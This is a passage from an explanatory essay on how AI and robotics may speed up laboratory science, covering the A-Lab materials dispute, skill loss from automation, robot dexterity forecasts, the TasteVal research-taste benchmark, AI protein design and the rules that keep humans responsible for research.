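These rules matter much less to an AI researcher with private money. GPT-5's search for cheaper protein production was a project between two companies, so no grant panel had to rank it against other proposals. A company with its own laboratory can give an AI system a budget. The requirements for animal licences and a chief investigator still apply, whoever pays.

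### The burden of knowledge

The institutions that give people these advantages are also slow and expensive. One reason is that as a field grows, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the "burden of knowledge". In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), he estimated that Nobel Prize winners and other noted inventors became active in research at about 23 at the start of the twentieth century, but at about 31 by its end. For someone who retires at 65, this shortens a research career by 19 per cent, from 42 years to 34.

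Such people are not typical scientists, and some of the delay may come from longer degrees and scarcer jobs rather than from having more to learn. But Jones also found, in *The Burden of Knowledge* (2009), that American inventors had become more specialised and worked in larger teams, as one would expect if individuals could no longer master enough by themselves.

A language model's developers pay most of the cost of training once and can then run as many copies as they have computers for. Starting another copy may take minutes, whereas training another expert like Hannah takes a decade. King expects thousands of AI Scientists to be able to work together on a single problem.

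A model also doesn't have to choose a specialty, which may help it find connections that specialists miss. King gives the early example of Don Swanson, who in 1986 combined separate sets of papers on fish oil, blood viscosity and Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, and proposed a link between the oil and the disorder that no publication had made. In Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, Andrew Beam, the chief technology officer of Lila Sciences, says that most Nobel prizes in biology have gone to people who connected separate areas. Lila sells AI for scientific reasoning, so Beam has an interest in this view, but Jones's findings suggest why such connections have become harder for any one person to make.

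A developer can withdraw a model, and a laboratory that only rents access can't keep a copy. The model may also retain nothing from its work in the laboratory, because a language model's training normally stops before its release. What it learns there lasts only if it is saved, as the LabApprentice system's rule for pouring water was, or if developers use the records to train a later model.

Zhu and Cai distinguish several things that people tend to group together as an agent's persistence, including memory of past episodes, records of unfinished tasks, learned skills and lasting authority. A laboratory that replaces its AI model could keep the old model's notes and scripts, but it would still have to check that the new model interprets them correctly, and decide again what the new model may do without approval.

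People also take knowledge with them when they leave, but laws and institutions have long provided for this. If Hannah changes jobs, she must make sure another licence holder takes responsibility for her animals. If she dies, her licence ends and the holder of the establishment's licence takes over.

### When a leading scientist dies

Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang measured part of what research loses when an expert dies. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), they identified 112 eminent life scientists who had died early and unexpectedly, and tracked their co-authors' publications. Sudden deaths are useful to study because they are unlikely to result from how the collaboration was going, whereas a quarrel or a move to another university might. After a death, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent on average and did not recover.

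The co-authors' loss of output depended more on how close their topics were to those of the scientist who had died than on whether they worked in the same place. They therefore seem to have lost a source of ideas more than daily help at the bench. This weakens the study as evidence for a lasting human advantage, because AI systems can already supply ideas most easily. The co-authors also kept more than 90 per cent of their output. But they were already trained and established, so the study can't show what would happen if the institutions that produce such scientists declined.

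An expert's continued presence in a field can also do harm. Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin found in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) that after an eminent scientist died, researchers who had never collaborated with that scientist published more in the field, and their new papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. An AI model that never retired could do similar harm if many laboratories relied on it to choose their questions. If its developer withdrew it, those laboratories would all lose it at once.

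### The A-Lab's new materials

One well-known dispute tested how well scientists vouch for discoveries that machines make. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, robots mix powders, heat them and measure the products by X-ray diffraction, which produces a pattern of peaks that depends on how a crystal's atoms are arranged. Software compares this pattern with the expected one, decides whether the synthesis worked and, if not, changes the recipe. In November 2023 the A-Lab team reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days.

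Just over three months later, chemists from Princeton and University College London rejected the central claim. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined 43 products, including those that had needed human intervention, and concluded that none was new. They praised the robotics and recipe planning. Their main criticism was of the last step, in which the software identified what the robots had made.

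Most of the trouble came from disorder in the crystals. Each element in an ordered crystal has its own positions, while in a disordered crystal two elements share the same positions at random, as sodium and potassium can in a mixed salt. The software had predicted ordered crystals, but Leeman and colleagues judged that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered versions. Ordering often adds peaks to the X-ray diffraction pattern or changes the peaks' height, but if the two elements scatter X-rays about equally, the ordered and disordered patterns may be impossible to tell apart.

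A close match with the expected pattern is then poor evidence. Let *O* be the odds, before the measurement, that a sample is the new material and not a known one. After the measurement, the odds are

*O* × *P*(pattern | new) / *P*(pattern | known)

where each *P* is the probability of getting that pattern from that material. If both materials would produce the pattern equally often, the fraction equals 1 and the odds stay the same, however good the match. This is why Leeman and colleagues want anyone who claims a new material to test whether known materials could explain the data as well.

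In January 2026 Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, the A-Lab team, published an *Author Correction*. They explained that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand, upheld 36 of 40 reported successes and classed the other four as inconclusive. They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The team has therefore given up the claim of scientific novelty, which had caused most of the excitement. It still maintains that the A-Lab made most of its targets, whereas Leeman and colleagues thought the laboratory had misidentified the large majority.

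Outside experts found the problems, named scientists had to respond, and *Nature* had reviewers assess the new analysis. These checks worked after publication, but named scientists had also signed the original paper, and the journal had accepted it. The correction took more than two years, although the experiments had taken only 17 days. A process this slow could not keep up with many laboratories like the A-Lab, which *Scientific American* reports now works through experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher.

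The dispute is good evidence that automated discoveries need independent checks, but not that people must always do them. Leeman and colleagues would like to see a reliable AI tool for analysing diffraction data. The difficulty is making machine checks independent. If two reviewers each miss a certain error 20 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 4 per cent of the time. That figure may rise to nearly 20 per cent if the second reviewer is a copy of the first and has the same blind spot. A different kind of measurement can help more than another reviewer, because no reviewer, human or machine, can tell two materials apart using only a diffraction pattern that both would produce.

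### Learning at the bench when machines do the work

The people who check automated experiments learned their skills largely by doing experiments themselves, and automation may remove that training. When the A-Lab's robots can't recover from a jammed rack or a spilled sample at night, a graduate student gets an alert, looks through the laboratory's cameras from bed and tries to fix the problem. A student who had never handled such samples might find it harder to recognise what had gone wrong.

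Hussein (2026) argues in *Balance human intuition with machine efficiency in scientific research* that young scientists are losing this experience. His example is the Western blot, a test that separates proteins in a gel, transfers them to a membrane and uses antibodies to find the one of interest. Someone who does it by hand learns how the gel behaves, how air bubbles ruin the transfer and which antibodies are troublesome, while someone who presses "start" on a machine may learn none of this. Hussein teaches biochemistry, and his argument is plausible, but he offers no data on whether students trained with machines become worse at spotting errors.

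Le Cong, a Stanford researcher, is more optimistic. He co-founded LabOS, the system that uses smart glasses to guide laboratory workers, and told GEN, a biotechnology magazine, that the distinction between senior and junior scientists in companies will blur as machines take over much of the hands-on work. This too is a prediction, and Cong has a commercial interest in it. It also leaves open how junior scientists would acquire the judgement that now comes with seniority.

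Matthew Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2019) compared surgical training in traditional and robotic operations. In traditional surgery, the senior surgeon needs help, so the trainee takes part. With a robot, the surgeon can control all the instruments from a console, and trainees in the study spent much of their time watching. Only a minority became skilled, often by practising in ways their hospitals did not officially approve.

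Experienced people can lose skills as well. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect growths in the bowel. Before the centres adopted it, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so a change in patients or workload might explain some of the fall.

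Neither study involved laboratory scientists, so they can't show how much skill laboratories would lose. Beane's finding is still a warning, because laboratories train beginners for much the same reason that surgeons did. A laboratory head who needs samples has a reason to teach a student to prepare them. Once a robot prepares them better, the laboratory head loses that reason, and the student's practice only adds to the laboratory's costs.

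How much hands-on experience matters depends on what the checker has to notice. Leeman and colleagues found the A-Lab's errors using their knowledge of crystals and diffraction, and didn't need to be skilled at grinding powders. Experience with equipment and samples was more relevant to the leaking seals on Google's furnace and the foam in Genentech's protein solutions. Hussein recommends that students learn techniques by hand before moving on to machines. Learning to do a Western blot by hand would take a small part of a doctorate, but someone would have to pay for experiments done only for training.

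Automation could also improve some of the training. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, told Scientific American that people lose interest when they have to wait three months for an answer, and ask different questions when answers come quickly. A student who waits three months for each result can complete about 16 rounds of experiments in a four-year doctorate. With weekly results, the student could complete about 200 and get far more practice at choosing experiments and interpreting results, though not at carrying them out.

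## How long the hurdles might last

People who forecast that robots will do laboratory work by a certain year may mean the year when one laboratory first gets a machine to do a task, when the machine does it reliably at a price ordinary laboratories can afford, or when most laboratories use it. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, opened rides without a safety driver to the public near Phoenix in 2020. By 2026 it operated in more than ten American cities, but people still drove nearly all the world's cars.

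The gaps can be just as long in science. The first automated blood analyser went on sale in 1957 and let one technician run 60 tests an hour. By the 1990s, according to Nautilus, drug companies were screening hundreds of thousands of compounds a day. But the equipment for operating on a mouse's brain has barely changed since the 1950s.

Even a cheap, reliable product spreads slowly if laboratories keep their old equipment. Suppose they replace one fifteenth of their instruments each year, an invented figure, and every new instrument accepts commands from software. It would take seven and a half years for half of all instruments to accept such commands.

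### What roboticists and laboratory builders expect

Michelle Lee, whose company Medra sells laboratory robots, told Nautilus in June 2026 that Medra would switch to humanoids in three years. Lee accepts that the hardware isn't good enough yet but expects it to become a commodity. Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley roboticist, called the plan "science fiction". Lee then said that humanoids in 2029 would not match every human movement, and estimated that full human dexterity was five to ten years away.

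Lee's shorter forecast is about what one company will buy, so it would come true even if the humanoids the company bought had clumsy hands. The longer forecast is about what a robot hand can do. Lee has a commercial reason to be optimistic but conceded the longer estimate under questioning, which makes it a little more credible.

Goldberg thinks researchers are "not even close" to replicating human dexterity, partly because people understand so little about the hand, and he doesn't estimate when they might succeed. But engineers can sometimes reproduce a skill without understanding it. The robots that completed most of Benjie Holson's household tasks, for example, learned from demonstrations, without a theory of touch.

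Jason Kelly, who runs Ginkgo Bioworks, which sells automated laboratories, told Scientific American in 2026 that automation in Ginkgo's laboratory is roughly where Waymo's cars were five years ago. If progress follows the same timeline, automated laboratories in 2031 would offer a dependable commercial service in a limited number of places. Ginkgo's engineers have to set up each new kind of experiment, much as Waymo has to map each new city before it can operate there. But Waymo only has to automate driving, whereas research involves thousands of procedures, many of which can't be done on Ginkgo's plates.

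King describes a longer-term goal, the Nobel Turing Challenge, which is to develop AI systems by 2050 that can automate Nobel-quality discoveries. He considers progress "ahead of schedule", though he has a personal interest in the field's success because he built two of its founding machines. The goal is demanding, but a few very well-equipped laboratories could meet it while most others continued to work by hand.

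King also argues that machines can already do the individual parts of science and that the remaining problem is to integrate them. In LabDex's chemistry tests, the best robot policy managed many single skills but rarely two or three in a row, which gives some support to this view of where the difficulty lies but less reason to expect a quick solution.

### Robots that build robots

More robots could make laboratory work cheaper and more widespread. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) consider what would happen if robots could build more robots. They call it a rough research note and express limited confidence in its conclusions.

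Davidson and Hadshar expect physical work to speed up later than cognitive work, and more slowly at first. Data on physical tasks is expensive to collect, and the tasks are more varied. A developer can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as training ends, but manufacturing millions of robots would take years. They also note that some technologies may not advance faster until this speed-up in physical work has begun, because their development depends on physical facilities for experiments.

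Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first of their three stages, in which AI systems direct human workers, could raise physical output about tenfold. Cameras and microphones would record the work, and the AI would advise each worker, improve whole factories and coordinate large projects. The estimate is the product of a factor of 2 for better individual work, 3 for better-run organisations and 2 for people moving from desk jobs to manual work, rounded down from 12.

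This stage needs no advance in robotics, so laboratories could reach it soonest. But the estimates come from differences between workers and firms across the economy rather than from laboratories. In the trial with laboratory novices, mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to the main outcome. Current models and smart glasses may help more, but even an organisation that works three times as efficiently can't speed up cell growth by the same amount.

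In the next stage, robots replace human physical labour, including the work of making robots. A group of factories would produce parts for machines that make other machines, until the group could reproduce itself, so no single robot would have to copy itself. Finally, in the nanotechnology stage, very small machines would build a wide range of structures. Small things are faster to make, and Davidson and Hadshar point out that fruit flies, which have brains, can double their population in days. They use this to suggest how fast machines might eventually multiply, but don't present it as a prediction.

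Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, compared with about two years for the computing power that a dollar buys and a year or less for AI algorithms. They base the robot figure on falling costs. A fall of 40 per cent a year halves the cost in about 1.4 years, and a fall of 15 to 20 per cent halves it in three to four. These figures help to forecast when robots will be affordable, but not when they will be dexterous, because robots can get cheaper without getting better at handling lab equipment.

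The most recent doubling in the number of robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long the first doubling by self-reproducing factories would take with plenty of AI labour to design and manage production. Their estimate is "on the order of a year" in the main text and "a few years" in an appendix. The difference matters because they expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the robot population.

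Suppose, for illustration, that each time the number of robots doubles three times, its growth rate doubles. If the first doubling takes one year, there are 8 times as many robots after 3 years and 64 times as many after 4.5 years. If the first doubling takes three years, the same increases take 9 and 13.5 years. Manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids by May 2025, so a 64-fold increase would give about six million. Both schedules start only once robots can do the factory work.

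### If AI can do every remote job

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that this condition may be easier to meet than it looks. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost. To do every remote job, such a system would have to master spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control, which it would also need to operate a robot.

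Binder thinks the hardware for much of this work already exists. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and they also use them to build structures under water and perform surgery. People with amputated hands farm and weld using two rigid hooks that have no sense of touch. An AI system wouldn't always need a hand either, because engineers could mount a tool directly on its arm.

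LabDex offers some support for this, because a human operator could steer its robot hand through even the workflow that no policy finished. But the tasks mostly involved glassware, which is very different from holding an anaesthetised mouse or teasing apart tissue.

Binder then uses 2017 US government data on what 402 industries buy from one another. If robots replaced all the workers and the economy reinvested its output in growth, production could double about every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. Growth would start more slowly because today's economy makes few robots. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, while robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

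Cost would not hold back the use of robots for long. A $30,000 robot that replaced labour costing $30 an hour and ran around the clock would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. It could take longer in a laboratory than in a factory, because a laboratory robot might be idle for much of the day while samples incubate.

Binder also considers tasks that remain impossible to automate. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people freed from the other 19 could do the remaining one. In a laboratory, those people might first need months of training to operate on mice.

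All of this depends on AGI, and Binder says nobody knows whether it will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He considers a few years of slow adoption minor by comparison, but they would matter a good deal to a laboratory deciding whether to train surgeons now.

### The case from hardware

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* disputes the idea that greater intelligence would soon solve robotics. Developers can test an AI model entirely on a computer, but they have to test a robot in the physical world, where trials are slow and failures expensive. Google once ran an "arm farm", where robots practised around the clock to produce training data, but later closed it.

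The magazine also considers robot hands too weak and not sensitive enough to touch. An average man can lift about 20 kilograms with each hand, while the Shadow Dexterous Hand can carry 4. Two other robot hands have only 17 and 94 touch sensors, compared with thousands in a human hand. Strength matters little for most laboratory work, since a full flask rarely weighs more than a kilogram or two. Touch matters more, but newer hands have cameras in their fingertips that record far more detail than so few sensors could.

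Its argument about motors is harder to dismiss. Electric motors produce little turning force for their weight, react slowly and work poorly when shrunk to fit a robot's finger. ARIA, a British government research agency, is funding alternatives, including artificial muscles in which a current squeezes droplets of liquid between layers of material. AI could suggest better materials and layouts, but someone would still have to build the devices and test whether they survive a month of heavy use.

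Developing better robot hands is itself experimental science, so an AI researcher would face the physical bottleneck while trying to remove it. How much this slows progress depends on whether simulations can replace prototypes. Simulations can already help arrange the magnets in a motor, but they are less reliable for predicting how a soft material wears when it rubs against glass all day.

Binder's argument and the magazine's conflict less than they seem to, because Binder's requires only machines good enough to run redesigned factories, while the magazine's is about whether robots could do every human task. Much laboratory work falls between those two standards. Engineers could redesign the handling of standard plates to suit simple machines long before a robot could operate on a mouse, so the hurdles will last longer in some areas of science than in others.

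| Forecaster | What they expect | Which date it concerns | Possible bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, in Nautilus, 2026 | Medra uses humanoids by about 2029 | First use by one company | Sells laboratory robots |
| Lee, in Nautilus, 2026 | Full human dexterity in 2031–2036 | First success | Sells laboratory robots |
| Goldberg, in Nautilus, 2026 | Human dexterity "not even close"; no year | First success | Has spent a career on the problem |
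| Kelly, in Scientific American, 2026 | Laboratory automation about five years behind Waymo | Reliable, affordable service | Sells automated laboratories |
| King, 2026 | Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050, ahead of schedule | First success | Helped found the field |
| Davidson and Hadshar, 2025 | Robot numbers first double in one to a few years, once robots build robots | Widespread use | No product to sell |
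| Binder, 2026 | An automated economy doubles output about yearly after AGI; no year for AGI | Widespread use | No product to sell |

### From 43 per cent failures to 0.1 per cent

None of these forecasters gives a rate at which laboratory robots are becoming more reliable, so the calculation below illustrates what different rates would imply and is not a forecast. It starts from the best policy in LabDex, which failed at 43 per cent of single skills, and ends at a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, low enough to complete a 100-step procedure about nine times in ten.

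If the failure rate halves every *H* years, the time it takes to fall from *f*₀ to *f*₁ is

*t* = *H* × log₂(*f*₀/*f*₁)

Here *f*₀/*f*₁ is 0.43/0.001, or 430, so reaching the target takes about 8.7 halvings. The robot would get there in 4.4 years, around 2031, at one halving every six months, or in 8.7 years, around 2035, at one halving a year.

| Time per halving | Years to 1% failures | Years to 0.1% | Years to 0.01% |
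|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.7 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| 1 year | 5.4 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
| 2 years | 10.9 | 17.5 | 24.1 |

A steady rate is a strong assumption, because early improvements remove common failures that appear in every batch of tests, while later ones depend on finding rare failures. Confirming a failure rate of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 successes in a row, or 100 hours at two minutes per attempt. If the first halving took six months and each later one took 20 per cent longer than the last, the robot would need nearly ten years instead of 4.4.

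Recovery could shorten the wait considerably. A robot that repaired 90 per cent of its failed steps before they did any damage could meet the target with an initial failure rate of 1 per cent. Reaching that rate would take 5.4 halvings, or 2.7 years at the faster rate. But if one failure in ten destroyed the sample, better repair skills could not raise the share of failures repaired above 90 per cent.

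Better hardware could bring several months' progress at once. When Han and colleagues added touch to a policy for twisting caps, its failure rate fell from 21 to 9 per cent, or about 1.2 halvings. At the faster rate, a similar gain across all steps would save about seven months. A laboratory could save more time by removing a difficult step, for example by buying a heater that accepts commands from software.

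If cameras alone could bring failures down to 2 per cent of steps but no further, a robot would complete only 13 per cent of 100-step procedures, and waiting longer wouldn't help. Developers would then need touch sensors, new motors or simpler procedures. The current failure rate is also uncertain, because LabDex tested a policy from 2025 and newer ones may already have halved it once or twice.

Even at 0.1 per cent, the calculation gives only the date when robots become reliable at the kinds of steps in the test. It leaves out the price of the robots and the years laboratories would take to buy them. It also doesn't apply to mouse surgery or other work that LabDex didn't include.

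### Choosing experiments well

An AI researcher could reduce the delay from slow bench work by running fewer experiments. In the project used earlier to illustrate Amdahl's law, faster thinking cut the total time from 100 weeks to 46. Suppose experiments take 30 of those 46 weeks. If the AI reached the same answer with less than half as many experiments, run one after another, they could take 13 weeks instead of 30, and the whole project could take 29.

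The best measurement of research taste comes from *TasteVal*, a benchmark that Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) released in October. They define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret results. They tested the last two in eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. The AI system under test proposed each experiment and drew conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same for every system, wrote and ran the programs. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing time on one high-end chip.

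They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard. If the expert needed *C*ₑ hours of computing to reach a certain score and the AI system needed *C*ₐ, its multiplier is

*M* = *C*ₑ / *C*ₐ

A system that reaches in 20 hours what the expert reached in 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 and a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 per run on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

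Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best models' multiplier had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Over nine months, the multiplier would grow about 1.6-fold at the old rate and eightfold at the new one. A forecast made in November 2025 by extending the existing trend would have been badly wrong, and the rates in the halving illustration could change just as abruptly.

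The models' final scores, relative to the expert's, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no such acceleration. Newer models reach a given result much faster, but the best result they can reach has improved more slowly. The added speed is useful when a laboratory only needs a catalyst that is good enough, but it helps less when no known approach works.

Several features of the test make it hard to apply the multiplier to a biology laboratory. Every experiment ran on a computer, and scoring was consistent and usually took less than ten minutes. Scientists also often have to work out for themselves how to measure success. When the team hid the scoring method in four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, but a second model showed a similar drop.

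The models were also worse than the strongest experts at judging whether a result was significant. Those experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment. Failing to repeat experiments would cause more trouble in a physical laboratory, where identical wells can differ by 40 per cent and a leaking furnace can make a good recipe fail.

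None of the 540 official model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component, nor did about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts' official submissions contained none either. The result therefore shows only that success on these tasks didn't require invention, not that people would have been more inventive.

TasteVal allowed one experiment at a time, so running fewer experiments saved time. But a biologist can test 384 mixtures at once on a plate, and leaving 200 wells empty saves ingredients without shortening the incubation. To finish this kind of work sooner, an AI researcher has to reduce the number of rounds, by learning more from each plate or by predicting some results without running the experiment.

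Models are getting better at predicting the results of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn asked them to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the results of earlier ones in the same run. The models had closed half the gap between the accuracy of a simple guess and the best accuracy that random variation allows. If the trend continued, they would close 90 per cent of it by October 2030, with a range from late 2029 to the end of 2031. That estimate applies to computer experiments in AI research, where the models had a tidy record of every earlier result.

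Taste in AI research could also bring forward the date Binder's argument depends on. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligent AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They describe this as a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes that progress on small tasks carries over to the much larger experiments at leading AI companies.

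Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that in political economy the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. This is some encouragement for laboratories that already have a question, although their designs, unlike those in political economy, have to work with the equipment and cells at hand.

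### Starting with better candidates

Drug discovery laboratories could do less testing if more of the molecules they tested worked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, released on 24 November 2026, describes an attempt to raise that success rate with general-purpose models. For each of five targets, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to it. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five.

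The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), in *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), reports that 35 of the 322 designs bound, a success rate of 10.9 per cent. GPT-6.2 did part of the design work, while specialised models supplied the proteins' amino acid sequences and selected which candidates to test. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, reported a success rate of 19 per cent. The figures come from separate experiments, so they are only roughly comparable.

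If each design has an independent chance *p* of binding, a laboratory that wants a 95 per cent chance of at least one success must test about

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

designs. That is 26 designs at 10.9 per cent and 15 at 19 per cent. Both numbers fit on a single 96-well plate, so the higher rate would save materials but little time. The large saving comes from having a success rate of this size at all, when the alternative is to screen many thousands of unselected molecules.

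The models did much better when they started from a protein known to bind. According to 凤凰网, they redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new sequences (70 per cent) bound. Of 272 redesigned fragments from five antibodies used as medicines, 179 (66 per cent) still bound. An AI system doing research may therefore need very few tests to vary something that works, but more to create something new.

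In a computer-based test of protein shapes, 43.7 per cent of the designs from OpenAI's latest internal model met the criteria, compared with 27.8 per cent of those from RFdiffusion. Laboratory tests have not yet confirmed that a larger share of the model's designs will bind.

Binding is also only an early step towards a drug. A protein may attach firmly to its target but have no useful effect in a cell, or it may harm a patient. The approach should transfer best to work on enzymes, catalysts and other problems where people have collected many known examples and can test each candidate cheaply. It offers much less to a neuroscientist studying memory, who may already have a good hypothesis but still has to operate on every mouse to test it.

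Better predictions often depend on new experiments, too. Brad Ringeisen, who directs the Innovative Genomics Institute in California, told Scientific American that biotechnology fails 90 per cent of the time. Laboratories could respond by running many more experiments at the same failure rate, or by building more accurate models of disease. Ringeisen prefers the second approach and cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, which learned from a large, carefully checked dataset. He worries that researchers short of money will train AI on whatever data exists. Fields without good data may need to do more bench work for some years before AI can reduce the amount required.

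Drug companies have so far reported smaller gains than these tests might suggest. Roche said in March 2026 that AI had helped it develop a cancer drug candidate 25 per cent faster than with conventional methods.

### Rules, money and trust

Improvements in robots or protein design don't automatically change who may lead a drug trial or sign a paper. Institutions sometimes respond to AI quickly, but a quick response doesn't necessarily give AI systems more freedom to do research. The NIH limited grant applications within about three years of ChatGPT's release, and medical journal editors and British funders revised their AI guidance during 2026. These changes mostly confirmed that a person must remain responsible.

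The US government has also been quick to fund automated laboratories. Scientific American reports that the US energy secretary opened a $47 million Ginkgo system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in December 2025. The system is part of the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to connect AI models, automated facilities and data from the national laboratories, with hundreds of millions of dollars in awards. Rivalry with China has helped make such laboratories a priority, even as the government has tried to cut other research.

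Shared standards and new regulations are taking longer. Erwin Gianchandani of the National Science Foundation is working on standards for the hardware, software and data of a national network of cloud laboratories. A federal commission on biotechnology has proposed sweeping regulatory changes, but Congress is considering them piece by piece, and some have not yet had hearings. In the meantime, a laboratory can buy a robot but may have trouble sharing experiments or data with other laboratories.

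Whether slow rule-making delays the use of machines depends on when it begins. Suppose robots need *M* years to become reliable and institutions need *R* years to agree how to use them. If institutions start now, laboratories wait for whichever takes longer. If institutions start only after the robots have proved reliable, laboratories wait *M* + *R* years. If *M* is 4.4 years, as in the halving illustration, and *R* is 3 years, an invented figure, the wait is 4.4 years with an early start and 7.4 years with a late one.

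Scientists may soon trust AI results that are easy to check, such as formal proofs. In materials science, errors like those in the A-Lab's paper may make them more cautious about the next automated laboratory. Michael Witherell, director of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which helps run the A-Lab, told Scientific American that the lab's job is to show that AI can double the pace of science. That aim is modest compared with the speed of the A-Lab's experiments, but it covers the whole research process, from choosing a question to producing a result that others accept.

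Binder expects regulation to slow automation but not stop it, because factories would move to places that allow them and other governments would see the profits. This argument applies well to routine chemistry, since a company can make a compound in one country and ship it to another. It is weaker for medicine, because a drug company that wants to sell in Britain has to satisfy British regulators wherever it ran the trial.

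Some rules don't depend on how well machines perform. Britain requires a health care professional to lead a drug trial, and a more dexterous robot would not remove the reason for that requirement. Regulators could amend it within a year or keep it indefinitely, and trends in robot reliability are of little use in predicting which they will do.
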